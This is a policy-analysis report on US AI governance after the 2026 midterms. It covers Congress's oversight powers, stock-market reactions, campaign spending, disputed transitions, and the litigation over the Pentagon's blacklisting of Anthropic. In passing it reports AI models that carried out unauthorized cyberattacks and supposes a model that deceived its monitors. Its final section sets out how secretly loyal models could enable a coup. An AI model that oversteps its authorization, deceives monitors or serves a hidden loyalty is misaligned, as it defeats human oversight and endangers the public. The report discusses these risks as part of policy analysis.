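Some Democrats went further in the weeks after the vote. In December Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan called for an immediate pause on advanced AI development, data center construction and chip sales to China (Popli, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*, 2026). By then Democrats were also citing the behavior of the models themselves, some of which had carried out unauthorized cyberattacks (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms*, 2026).

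A majority can do several things without the president. Committee chairs choose which bills get a hearing and can compel witnesses to testify. Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said AI executives should testify under oath. In October, Democrats on House committees had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI did things its designers had not intended. The companies could decline to answer a minority's letter, but from January the same members can issue subpoenas. The Senate majority can also refuse to confirm the president's nominees, including anyone he picks to run an agency that tests AI.

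### The proposed select committee on AI

Congress has no committee whose main subject is AI. Commerce, Judiciary, Armed Services and others each handle part of it, so a single bill may need the consent of several chairs. In September Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a bipartisan Senate select committee to coordinate the work (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

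After the election, AI oversight became part of the contest for Senate majority leader. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland was challenging Schumer for the post, and on November 19 Hickenlooper wrote to both. His letter (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026) asked the next leader for a "day-one plan" to support outside evaluation of AI models, reduce cyber and biological risks and hold companies accountable. He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without people directing the work, and proposed a Select Committee on AI with the "power and resources" to help the Senate keep pace. According to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026), Senate Democrats were still debating how to set up guardrails quickly.

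Van Hollen replied with a somewhat different design (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). He would move existing bipartisan bills through the Senate, create a bipartisan joint committee, and give existing committees a stronger role in overseeing the industry. Unlike a Senate select committee, a joint committee would include House members and so need the House's agreement.

The Senate can create a select committee by its own resolution, so the president could not veto one, although opponents could filibuster the resolution. The committee's value would depend on its powers. Most select committees investigate and report but leave writing bills to the permanent committees. A committee with that limited role could build expertise and question executives in public, but Commerce and Judiciary would still decide what reached the floor. Giving it power over bills could let it move faster,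 but the chairs who would lose that power have good reason to resist.

### What divided government still prevents

President Trump stays in office until January 20, 2029. The table shows how many Republican votes Democrats would need if every member voted and every Democrat agreed.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats have | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End debate on a bill in the Senate | 60 | 54 to 56 | 4 to 6 |
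| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 54 to 56 | 11 to 13 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | at least 258 | at most 32 |

Four to six Republican senators could realistically support a moderate testing bill, since Republicans have already sponsored such bills. Getting 11 to 13 to vote against their own president would be much harder. Claims Journal reports that any AI legislation is unlikely to pass while Trump is president, because he has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules.

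The president's opposition to AI legislation may be softer than it sounds, since his administration already approves advanced models before their release. Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks legislation is more likely than people expect, partly because a crisis could create enough support to overcome the president. He also notes that Democrats could attach AI rules to bills that Congress must pass every year.

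Congress has enacted AI legislation over a veto before, by including it in a defense bill. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defense bill, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits. Congress overrode him on January 1, 2021. The bill contained the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which still organizes federal AI research. Hardly any members voted to override because of AI, so this method is attractive to a party that could not override a veto on AI alone.

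Divided government also constrains the president. Trump wanted Congress to override state AI laws with a light national standard, but a Democratic House is unlikely to pass one without strong safety rules attached. If neither side compromises, the state laws remain. This is probably why Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms, though the elections could still lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

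Democrats may not agree among themselves either. According to Mesa, President Biden's main spending plan collapsed in a fight within the party even though Democrats had held the White House and both chambers of Congress in 2021. The Democratic Socialists of America backed at least five of the winning candidates in 2026, while moderates such as James Talarico of Texas won Senate seats in states that Trump had carried.

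### Why technology shares fell after the vote

On November 5, two days after the election, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent, its worst day since April 2025. The Nasdaq's 100 largest companies lost $2.5 trillion in value, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Most accounts blamed the vote, and NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) attributed the losses to fear of a crackdown on AI by the new Congress and states.

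The pattern of losses fits that explanation. Companies that depend on new data centers fell most. The chipmaker AMD lost 17 percent, Nvidia 9 percent and several data center operators more than 14 percent, while Amazon and Alphabet lost only 2.2 percent each. The timing also fits. The results were mostly clear by November 4, and shares linked to data centers dropped that day, even though relief that control of Congress was settled lifted the rest of the market. Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, attributed the later fall to fears that new Democratic governors would pause data centers.

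AI stocks were already falling for other reasons before the vote. Higher interest rates since late summer had made it harder for smaller data center companies to borrow, and investors doubted that the large spending on AI would pay off. The Nasdaq closed at 24,579 on November 6 after rising 1.09 percent, according to Mollman (2026), in *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*. That implies a close of about 24,310 on November 5 and 25,730 on November 4. The November 5 close was almost 12 percent below the October 6 record, which puts the record at around 27,600. More than half of the fall therefore came before November 5, though some of that may have been because investors expected a Democratic victory.

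The losses also reversed quickly. By November 11 the market was nearly back to its pre-sell-off level, and the data center company CoreWeave had jumped 24.7 percent (Choe 2026, *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%*). Democrats had not dropped any of their plans in those few days. The vote probably set off the sell-off, but investors either overreacted or soon decided that the new Congress could do little.

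The governors may matter more than Congress, because Trump cannot veto their decisions. Michael O'Rourke, a strategist at the brokerage JonesTrading, expected slower data center construction to be the lasting theme because Democrats had won so many governorships. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Greg Abbott after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centers. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put about 30 percent of the American data center capacity due in 2028 at risk. If 30 percent of each year's new capacity arrived a year late, the formula in the previous section would give a loss of about 2.6 months of growth.

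Falling share prices can slow data center construction even if no rules change, because companies that borrow to build must pay more for their loans. On November 5 the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record of about $1.27 million a year for every $10 million of debt. A lasting crash would have affected AI more than most of the bills now before Congress.

### Rules that one president makes and the next drops

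The change of president in January 2025 affected AI rules more directly than the midterms have so far, because President Biden had mostly acted through executive orders and agency rules.

| Biden administration's action | Date | What the Trump administration did | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order that made developers of the largest models report their training and safety tests | October 30, 2023 | Revoked it | January 20, 2025 |
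| AI Safety Institute, a government office for testing models | November 2023 | Renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its mission | June 2025 |
| Rules for how federal agencies use AI | March 28, 2024 | Replaced them | April 3, 2025 |
| Limits on chip exports, country by country | January 13, 2025 | Announced their end two days before companies had to comply | May 13, 2025 |
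| Order opening federal land to AI data centers | January 14, 2025 | Revoked it and issued its own | July 23, 2025 |

The reporting order lasted less than 15 months. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed regulation to carry it out in September 2024 but never finalized it. Biden announced the last two items in the table in his final week, when he still had full legal power but no time left to defend them.

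Some AI policies survived changes of president. Biden kept Trump's 2019 order on AI research, and Trump kept the basic American controls on chip sales to China from 2022. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act is still law, since a president cannot revoke a statute. A dropped policy can also return, as government testing did. Gardels reports in *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI* that in summer 2026 the White House was asking companies to submit models voluntarily before release. By December it was telling frontier developers to hire outside auditors, which made Trump's oversight stricter than Biden's had been, although Trump had revoked Biden's order.

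Companies and foreign governments have a reason to take a rule less seriously if they expect the next president to cancel it. Suppose a president with two years left orders AI developers to build a secure testing facility. It costs $30 million, and a company that refuses loses $10 million a year in fines and federal contracts. If the next president keeps the order, it lasts four more years. With p as the chance that the next president cancels it, the order's expected life in years is:

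2 + 4(1 − p)

A company that only cares about money builds the facility if it expects the order to last more than three years, which is the case when p is below 75 percent. At p = 50 percent, the expected life is four years and the penalties for refusing would total $40 million, so the company builds. At 90 percent, the figures are 2.4 years and $24 million, so it pays the penalties and waits. With only one year left in the president's term, the threshold falls to 50 percent. The order therefore gives the company less reason to build as an election approaches, even if its text and penalties stay the same. A statute with a 10 percent chance of repeal is well below both thresholds, so the company would build.

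The United States left the Paris climate agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Foreign governments that watched this would probably want any AI deal with the United States to deliver its benefits quickly, or want Congress to approve it.

The argument has limits, because companies often want the facility anyway to meet similar requirements from a customer, a state law or the European Union. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory tests. A company that expects a stricter president after 2028 also has a reason to keep testing under a lenient one, so expected reversals weaken deregulation as well as regulation. They matter most for expensive rules that only one party wants, which would probably include a costly limit on training.

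### The 2028 election and the splits inside each party

Gardels, editor of the magazine Noema, expects 2028 to be the first American "AI election". Many of the proposals he describes concern who gets the money AI makes. Gavin Newsom, whom many consider the early frontrunner for the Democratic nomination, has long argued for a fund in which families own shares of the AI economy. He also signed California's frontier safety law and opposes a proposed one-time state tax on billionaires. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants higher taxes on corporations and capital gains, starting with an excise tax on large data centers. Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a one-time 50 percent tax on the leading AI companies, payable in their own stock.

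Of these, the Sanders plan would do most to change who controls AI. The government would hold voting shares and an equal number of seats on each company's board, and could block decisions it thought harmful. Sam Altman of OpenAI met Sanders and agreed with the general idea, but called 50 percent too extreme and suggested a 2.5 percent tax, also paid in shares. Trump, who cannot run again, said there was "something very interesting" about public ownership. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican, supports a public wealth fund but opposes direct government ownership, and would have people hold index or mutual funds instead.

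It is too early to know which of these politicians will run. Their range of positions is still useful for scenarios, because a president who follows Sanders would seek government seats on company boards, while one who follows Cruz would not.

Divisions within each party are about as important as those between them. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described some Democrats as willing to compromise with Republicans and others as wanting sweeping regulation. In the autumn, Democratic positions ranged from Schumer's focus on electricity bills to Slotkin's pause. Among Republicans, Gardels reports that technology enthusiasts opposed even the White House's voluntary testing because they thought it would help China. Touchberry's *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (2026) found that Democrats generally favored more regulation,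 but that both parties were divided internally. A forecaster who knew only which party would win in 2028 could therefore predict fairly little about frontier AI policy.

### What the AI industry's campaign money bought

The AI industry is also split, and its two sides spent heavily against each other in 2026. They used super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rule that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election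 bet lost in South Carolina*).

More than a quarter of that went to one Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future tried to defeat Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act. The next table lists the main races. Figures for the first two are from Stan, and the rest are from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
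| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham, Republican | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers, Republican | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins, Republican | Collins lost |
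| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques, Republican, in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans, Republican | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, Republican, in his primary | Ricketts won |

Counts of the money differ slightly. White puts the South Carolina figure at nearly $4.1 million. The Intercept's analysis of federal records, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026), found $21.3 million for the Bores race.

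The results look terrible for Leading the Future, and Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But 2026 was a very bad year for Republicans, and most of the Republicans whom either side backed in close races lost, as they might well have done without the AI money. Mollman reports from Newsweek's scorecard of AI positions that members of Congress who supported data centers were more likely to lose their seats, but party explains some of that pattern because Republicans support data centers more on average. White's total of $74.7 million for losing bets in the competitive races decided by November 4 also includes more than $64 million that the cryptocurrency industry spent in Ohio.

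The New York primary is better evidence, because party played no part in it. Leading the Future got the result it paid for, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and Bores told The Intercept that the spending had raised the issue's profile. In South Carolina, Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, used the industry's support against Graham, calling her "Data Center Darline".

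By the autumn the super PACs had grown cautious. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that they were changing tactics after a backlash in both parties. Only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, according to Bot Mutiny. Much of the rest went to candidates in safe seats, which may still earn the lobby goodwill from members of Congress who were going to win anyway. Leading the Future had also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules. It ended the campaign with just over $20 million, which it can spend before 2028.

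### From election day to inauguration

The 2026 results left little room to dispute control of the House. White listed four races as too close to call the morning after the vote, but Democrats could lose 40 of their 258 seats and keep a majority. The Constitution makes each chamber the judge of its own members' elections, so a dispute over a single seat could decide control only if the House were almost evenly split.

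A dispute could start at more points in a presidential election. Congress tightened the rules in 2022, after Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol on January 6, 2021 to stop Congress from confirming Biden's victory. The dates below are for 2028.

| Date | Legal step | Where a dispute could enter |
|---|---|---|
| November 7, 2028 | Voters choose each state's electors, who formally elect the president | Recounts and lawsuits over which ballots count |
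| By December 13 | Each state's governor or another named official certifies its electors | The official refuses, or certifies the wrong candidate's electors. A candidate can go to a special federal court, with a fast appeal to the Supreme Court |
| December 19 | Electors vote | Rival groups claim to be the real electors |
| January 3, 2029 | The new Congress meets | The House cannot agree on a Speaker. In 2023 it took until January 7 |
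| January 6 | Congress counts the votes | Members object. An objection needs a fifth of each chamber to be heard and a majority of both to succeed |
| January 20, noon | The president's term ends | No one has qualified to take over |

If no candidate has a majority of the electors, the House chooses the president. Each state's delegation has one vote, and a candidate needs 26 to win. If the House has not chosen by January 20, the new vice president acts as president. If there is no new vice president, the Speaker can resign from Congress and act as president. The law therefore covers almost every case, but people may not accept the outcome.

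Delay in settling an election does damage even when the legal process works. The dispute over Florida's votes in 2000 lasted 36 days, and the 9/11 Commission later found that it had cut the normal transition in half and slowed the new administration in getting key officials into place. In 2020 the head of the agency that releases transition money waited until November 23 to recognize Biden as the apparent winner. Under the 2022 rules, both candidates' teams can receive transition support if neither has conceded within five days of the election.

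### A disputed result during fast AI progress

Few publications seem to consider a disputed transition during fast AI progress, and neither *AI 2027* nor *AI 2040* includes a disputed result. The argument below is therefore based on the legal timetable, with little published analysis to check it against.

The 74 days between the election and the inauguration are a long time if AI is advancing quickly. At the rate McGuire expects, the capabilities of leading models would grow by about half during an ordinary transition. In *AI 2027*, the political system has five months to respond, and a transition would take up about half of that time.

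A sitting president keeps all the powers of the office until noon on January 20, even if the election result is disputed. He could still sign executive orders, change export controls, use the Defense Production Act, expand a contract with an AI laboratory or tell his officials to approve a model. Outgoing presidents do use such powers, as Biden did in his last week. An outgoing president whose party might lose power has an extra reason to act quickly.

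Other decisions would probably stall. Unfinished bills would lapse with the old Congress on January 3. Senators would be slow to confirm a new head for a testing agency or approve a treaty before they knew who would be president. A foreign government would have little reason to sign an agreement that the next president might reject within weeks. Companies could delay voluntary commitments they would rather make to the winner. AI training would continue because it doesn't need federal approval.

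If a dispute over a presidential election lasted past January 20, someone would be acting as president with full legal powers while part of the country, perhaps including some officials, thought the job belonged to someone else. A company ordered to shut down a dangerous model could then ask a court whether the person who gave the order had the authority to give it. A laboratory that briefs the White House on an unreleased model would also have to decide whom to brief.

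There are good reasons to think all this is unlikely. Disputes as serious as those of 2000 and 2020 are rare, those two ended before inauguration day, and the 2022 law closed some of the gaps that Trump's supporters tried to use. But powerful AI could make a dispute more likely, because a defeated candidate who believed that the next president would control a superintelligence would have much more to lose by conceding.

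An emergency order restricting an AI company could expire during even an ordinary presidential transition. Suppose that Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act, which limits first emergency orders to 45 days, and that on December 15, 2028 the Secretary of Commerce ordered a company to stop developing a model that had deceived its monitors. A 45-day order would expire on January 29, 2029, nine days into the new administration. The secretary would normally have left by then, so an acting official would have to decide whether to renew the order for up to 90 days. If the presidency were still in dispute, the company could challenge the renewal on the ground that no lawful president had chosen that official. A first order lasting 90 days would run until March 15, leaving more time for a new secretary to take office.

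## Court fights over presidential power and AI companies

A company that receives a presidential order can ask a court whether the president had the legal power to issue it. AI companies had little reason to do so until February 2026, when the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, blacklisted Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. Two courts have reached opposite rulings on the blacklisting. The Supreme Court's 2026 decisions on tariffs and on firing regulators also affect what a president can do to an AI company.

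### What a president can do without a new law

Congress has given presidents many powers over private companies, often in old and broadly worded laws. The table lists the ones that matter most for AI.

| Power | Source | What a president could do to an AI company | What a court would ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Contracting laws and the government's freedom to choose suppliers | Stop buying its models, or buy only on looser terms | Did officials follow contracting rules? Were they punishing the company for its speech? |
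| Security designation | Supply-chain laws passed in 2010 and 2018 | Exclude it from military systems, even as a subcontractor | Does the company fit the legal definition of a risk? Did officials take the required steps? |
| Defense Production Act | A 1950 law | Put government orders ahead of other customers', allocate its services and facilities, demand information | Does the order promote national defense, and do the act's words cover it? |
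| Emergency economic powers | International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) | Block deals in which foreigners have an interest, such as an investment or a cloud contract | Is there a declared emergency with a foreign source? Does the act authorize this measure? |
| Export licenses | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Require a license before it sends chips or models abroad | Mostly whether officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded the act, since Congress exempted these decisions from ordinary review |

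The Defense Production Act is probably the strongest of these powers over an AI developer that sells mainly to Americans. In 2020 President Trump used it to make General Motors produce ventilators, and in 2023 President Biden relied on its information-gathering power for his order on reporting AI training. No court has decided whether a president could use it to make an AI company drop limits on how customers use its models. The government could argue that it was only ordering a service the company already sells. The company could answer that Commerce Department regulations let a supplier reject a priority order from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. A president could have those regulations rewritten, but that takes time. Willfully disobeying a valid order is a crime, punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

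A company that sues can first ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can issue within days. It can then ask for a preliminary injunction, which usually takes a few weeks and blocks the government's action until the case ends. To get an injunction, the company must show that it will probably win and that waiting would cause harm money could not repair. The judge also weighs the harm to the government and the public. An appeal often takes most of a year, and a higher court can suspend the injunction in the meantime. In 2025 the Supreme Court limited injunctions to the relief the plaintiffs need, so a win for one AI company doesn't automatically protect its rivals.

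### How the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). U.S. defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, officials asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. The bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, and could not change or shut down a model after delivering it.

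On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later observed that the threats contradicted each other, because the designation would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security and the act would treat it as essential.

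Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, basing it on a four-page memo that an under secretary had written after the public announcements. He used both the 2010 and the 2018 supply-chain laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that Congress sends challenges under the 2018 law straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court.

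### Why two courts reached opposite results

In California, Lin blocked the president's order, Hegseth's boycott and the designation under the 2010 law on March 26, four weeks after the announcements. The injunction left the department free to change suppliers by lawful means (Lin, 2026). A Pentagon official said the ban still stood, according to Breaking Defense (2026). He was partly right, because the injunction did not cover the separate designation under the 2018 law. By then, government lawyers had retreated from Hegseth's boycott, telling the court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the department, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

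Lin's final judgment on August 27 made the ban on these actions permanent. She found that officials had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing the government and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The 2010 law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do either. The memo had warned that the company could disable Claude during a military operation, but the government's lawyers later stopped relying on that claim. Officials had also skipped a required step, since nothing in the record showed which milder measures they had considered. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the memo's author had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

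Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers by telling agencies to stop using a supplier, because the company had argued it only in passing. Anthropic won largely because officials attacked it in public and wrote their reasons afterwards. Lin's judgment would still allow a more careful administration to quietly choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit declined on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the military's AI purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the California case, Anthropic presented evidence that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

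In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit voted two to one on September 25 to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. The 2018 law behind the designation covers the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority used a dictionary meaning of "manipulate", roughly to operate or control something skillfully, which requires no bad motive. Under that reading, a supplier that enforces limits on its own product can be a security risk. The majority also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused certain contract terms, not because of its speech (Reason, *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026).

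Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at people who subvert systems by deception, and warned that the majority's definition would catch any contractor willing to enforce limits that the department finds unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also argues that Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat from the one the dictionary suggests. Still, a practical argument for the majority's result is that a military that depends on a tool in combat needs to know in advance that it can use it, and a supplier's good intentions don't guarantee that.

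On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and by late November the court had not answered. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because in three major cases since 2018 the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. The California and Washington rulings concern different statutes, so both can stand. If they do, the military can exclude an AI company from its systems over contract terms, but it cannot order defense contractors to stop all business with that company.

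### Tariffs and emergency powers

In April 2025 Trump used IEEPA, the 1977 emergency law, to impose tariffs on most imports. According to the National Agricultural Law Center, five businesses sued that month and won in two lower courts, but the appeals court left the tariffs in place while the government appealed. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the words "regulate" and "importation" did not give the president such a sweeping power.

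That decision is final, but the government had already collected more than $130 billion in tariffs according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, or more than $200 billion according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Media Roundup*. The justices gave no guidance on refunds. Within hours of the ruling, the administration imposed replacement tariffs under Section 122 of a 1974 trade law, which caps them at 15 percent and 150 days unless Congress extends them.

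An AI company could use the Supreme Court's tariff ruling to argue that vague emergency language in a statute does not let a president tax its models or take over its operations. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) would still let him block a Gulf state's investment in a data center or stop a cloud provider from serving Chinese customers. The tariff case also shows how much a president can do before he loses in court. He collected the tariffs for ten months and had another statute ready when the Court struck them down.

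### Who can fire the people who regulate AI

In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed him to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. A district judge ruled for her that July. In September the Supreme Court's order in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2025) kept her out of office while the case continued.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected members of the Federal Trade Commission from being fired without cause. The decision probably also removes protection from other commissions that sue in federal court, write binding rules or judge claims, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. On the same day, the court did not let Trump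 fire a governor of the Federal Reserve, according to the National Constitution Center. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, told the ABA Journal that the Slaughter opinion was exceptionally broad.

This makes it hard for Congress to create an AI regulator independent of the White House. A president could probably fire the leaders of the agency Abdul El-Sayed proposes. The three December bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which already answers to the president. In either design, a president who disliked a test result could replace the official who issued it.

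Supporters of the majority opinion say this makes agencies accountable, since voters can punish a president for what his agencies do but cannot vote out a commissioner. Congress can still spread power outside the executive branch by letting states enforce a federal testing law, requiring the regulator to send test results to committee members from both parties, or letting people sue companies that release a model without passing the tests.

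### Could a president hand rivals' data centers to the leading company?

Suppose the leading AI company's rivals in *AI 2027* refused to give up their computing power, and the president ordered them to let the leader use their data centers. This would raise the leader's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent.

The president's best authority for giving one AI company the use of its competitors' data centers would be the Defense Production Act's allocation power, which covers "materials, services, and facilities". The act's definition of facilities includes buildings, and an order could leave the owners with their property while directing who uses the machines. The competitors would have a strong counterargument, because the original 1950 act had a separate section that let the president requisition property, and Congress let it lapse in 1953. If "allocate" already covered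 taking over a competitor's data centers, that section would have had little purpose.

Other authorities look weaker. IEEPA requires a foreign interest, which most of these data centers lack. A 1948 law lets the president take over a plant that refuses a military order, but the order must be for goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces, and the government would then run the plant itself. Without a statute, the president would have to rely on his constitutional powers, as Truman did in April 1952 when he seized the steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, and Truman returned the mills.

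The rivals would probably win if judges read the Defense Production Act the way the Supreme Court read IEEPA. But a broad dictionary reading of "allocate", like the D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate", could favor the president. A wartime order would probably help him too.

How long an order stays in force may matter more than the final ruling. If the order raises the leader's share of computing power from 20 to 50 percent, each day it is in force gives the leader the equivalent of 1.5 extra days at its former computing power. The table uses the durations of real orders and assumes that rivals need two weeks to connect their machines.

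| If the courts act as they did in | Days until the order stops | Extra computing power, in days of the leader's former capacity |
|---|---|---|
| California, for Anthropic (injunction plus a seven-day delay) | 34 | 30 |
| The 1952 steel seizure | 55 | about 62 |
| The tariff case | 324 | 465 |

A month of extra computing power would help the leader but probably not decide the race, while more than a year's worth might. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether a judge blocks the order early. Government lawyers would argue that an injunction is unnecessary because the Constitution entitles owners to payment for property the government takes. The rivals would answer that no payment could restore their position in a market that changes every month. An injunction would also be only a partial remedy, because the leader's researchers would keep what they had learned even if a judge ordered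 the leader to return the machines and delete a model trained on them.

The rivals could also delay handing over their passwords until a judge ruled, since the maximum fine is trivial for them. The president would then have to threaten their government contracts or export licenses, or make a deal.

If the companies do make a deal, courts may never consider the transfer. The act protects companies from claims for damages when obeying an order makes them break a contract, so a customer who lost access to a data center would find it hard to sue. It also provides a defense against antitrust claims for certain voluntary agreements that the government approves. Employees, competitors outside the deal and members of Congress could object, but most of them would struggle to show the direct injury needed to sue.

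### Divided power as a safeguard against an AI-enabled coup

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research nonprofit, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a few people seize control of a country. Coups have so far required the cooperation of many people, especially soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Their refusal would no longer matter if AI systems could do their jobs.

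"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone inside an AI company could train models to be secretly loyal to them, and that loyalty could spread as governments and armies adopt the models. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design and strategy. All three become easier when one project builds the most capable systems and few outsiders can inspect it.

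Divided power makes it harder for a president to take control of advanced AI. When there are several leading AI companies, a president who wants an obedient model has to find a company willing to build it, and rival companies have the skill to examine each other's models and a reason to report what they find. Judges can delay a merger of the companies, and congressional committees can ask who has access to the strongest systems. Researchers at Forethought recommend that armies buy AI from several suppliers, and that governments avoid centralizing its development unless they must do so to reduce other risks.

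The Anthropic dispute offers some support for this. Anthropic refused terms it thought dangerous, a judge protected it from the widest retaliation, and federal agencies obeyed her injunction for more than five months even though the government was still fighting the case. But the military had another supplier within hours, so the refusal did not stop it from getting AI without Anthropic's limits. Refusal works as a safeguard only if every company that could do the job refuses, or if a law forbids the use.

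In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the case for a single national project. He predicted that the government would take charge of building superintelligence by about 2027 or 2028. He argued that no start-up could keep its secrets from foreign spies, and that an elected government with courts and a military chain of command was safer than a private chief executive. Senator Sanders's plan for the government to hold shares and board seats in AI companies would give the government less control than a national project would.

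In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill wrote that a single project would reduce racing among Western companies but might intensify the race with China, and that its effect on security was unclear. They tentatively concluded that centralizing would be bad because it would concentrate power. Aschenbrenner would reply that the government's own checks make that concentration acceptable. The *Slaughter* ruling weakens this reply, because a president can now probably fire the head of almost any agency that would oversee the project.

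### The argument that division leaves decisions to companies

Joel Thayer, who supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, makes the best-known objection to the California ruling. He accepts that a company may criticize the government or refuse its business, but in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) he says the ruling neglects the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Voters did not choose Anthropic's chief executive and cannot remove him if they think his limits are wrong.

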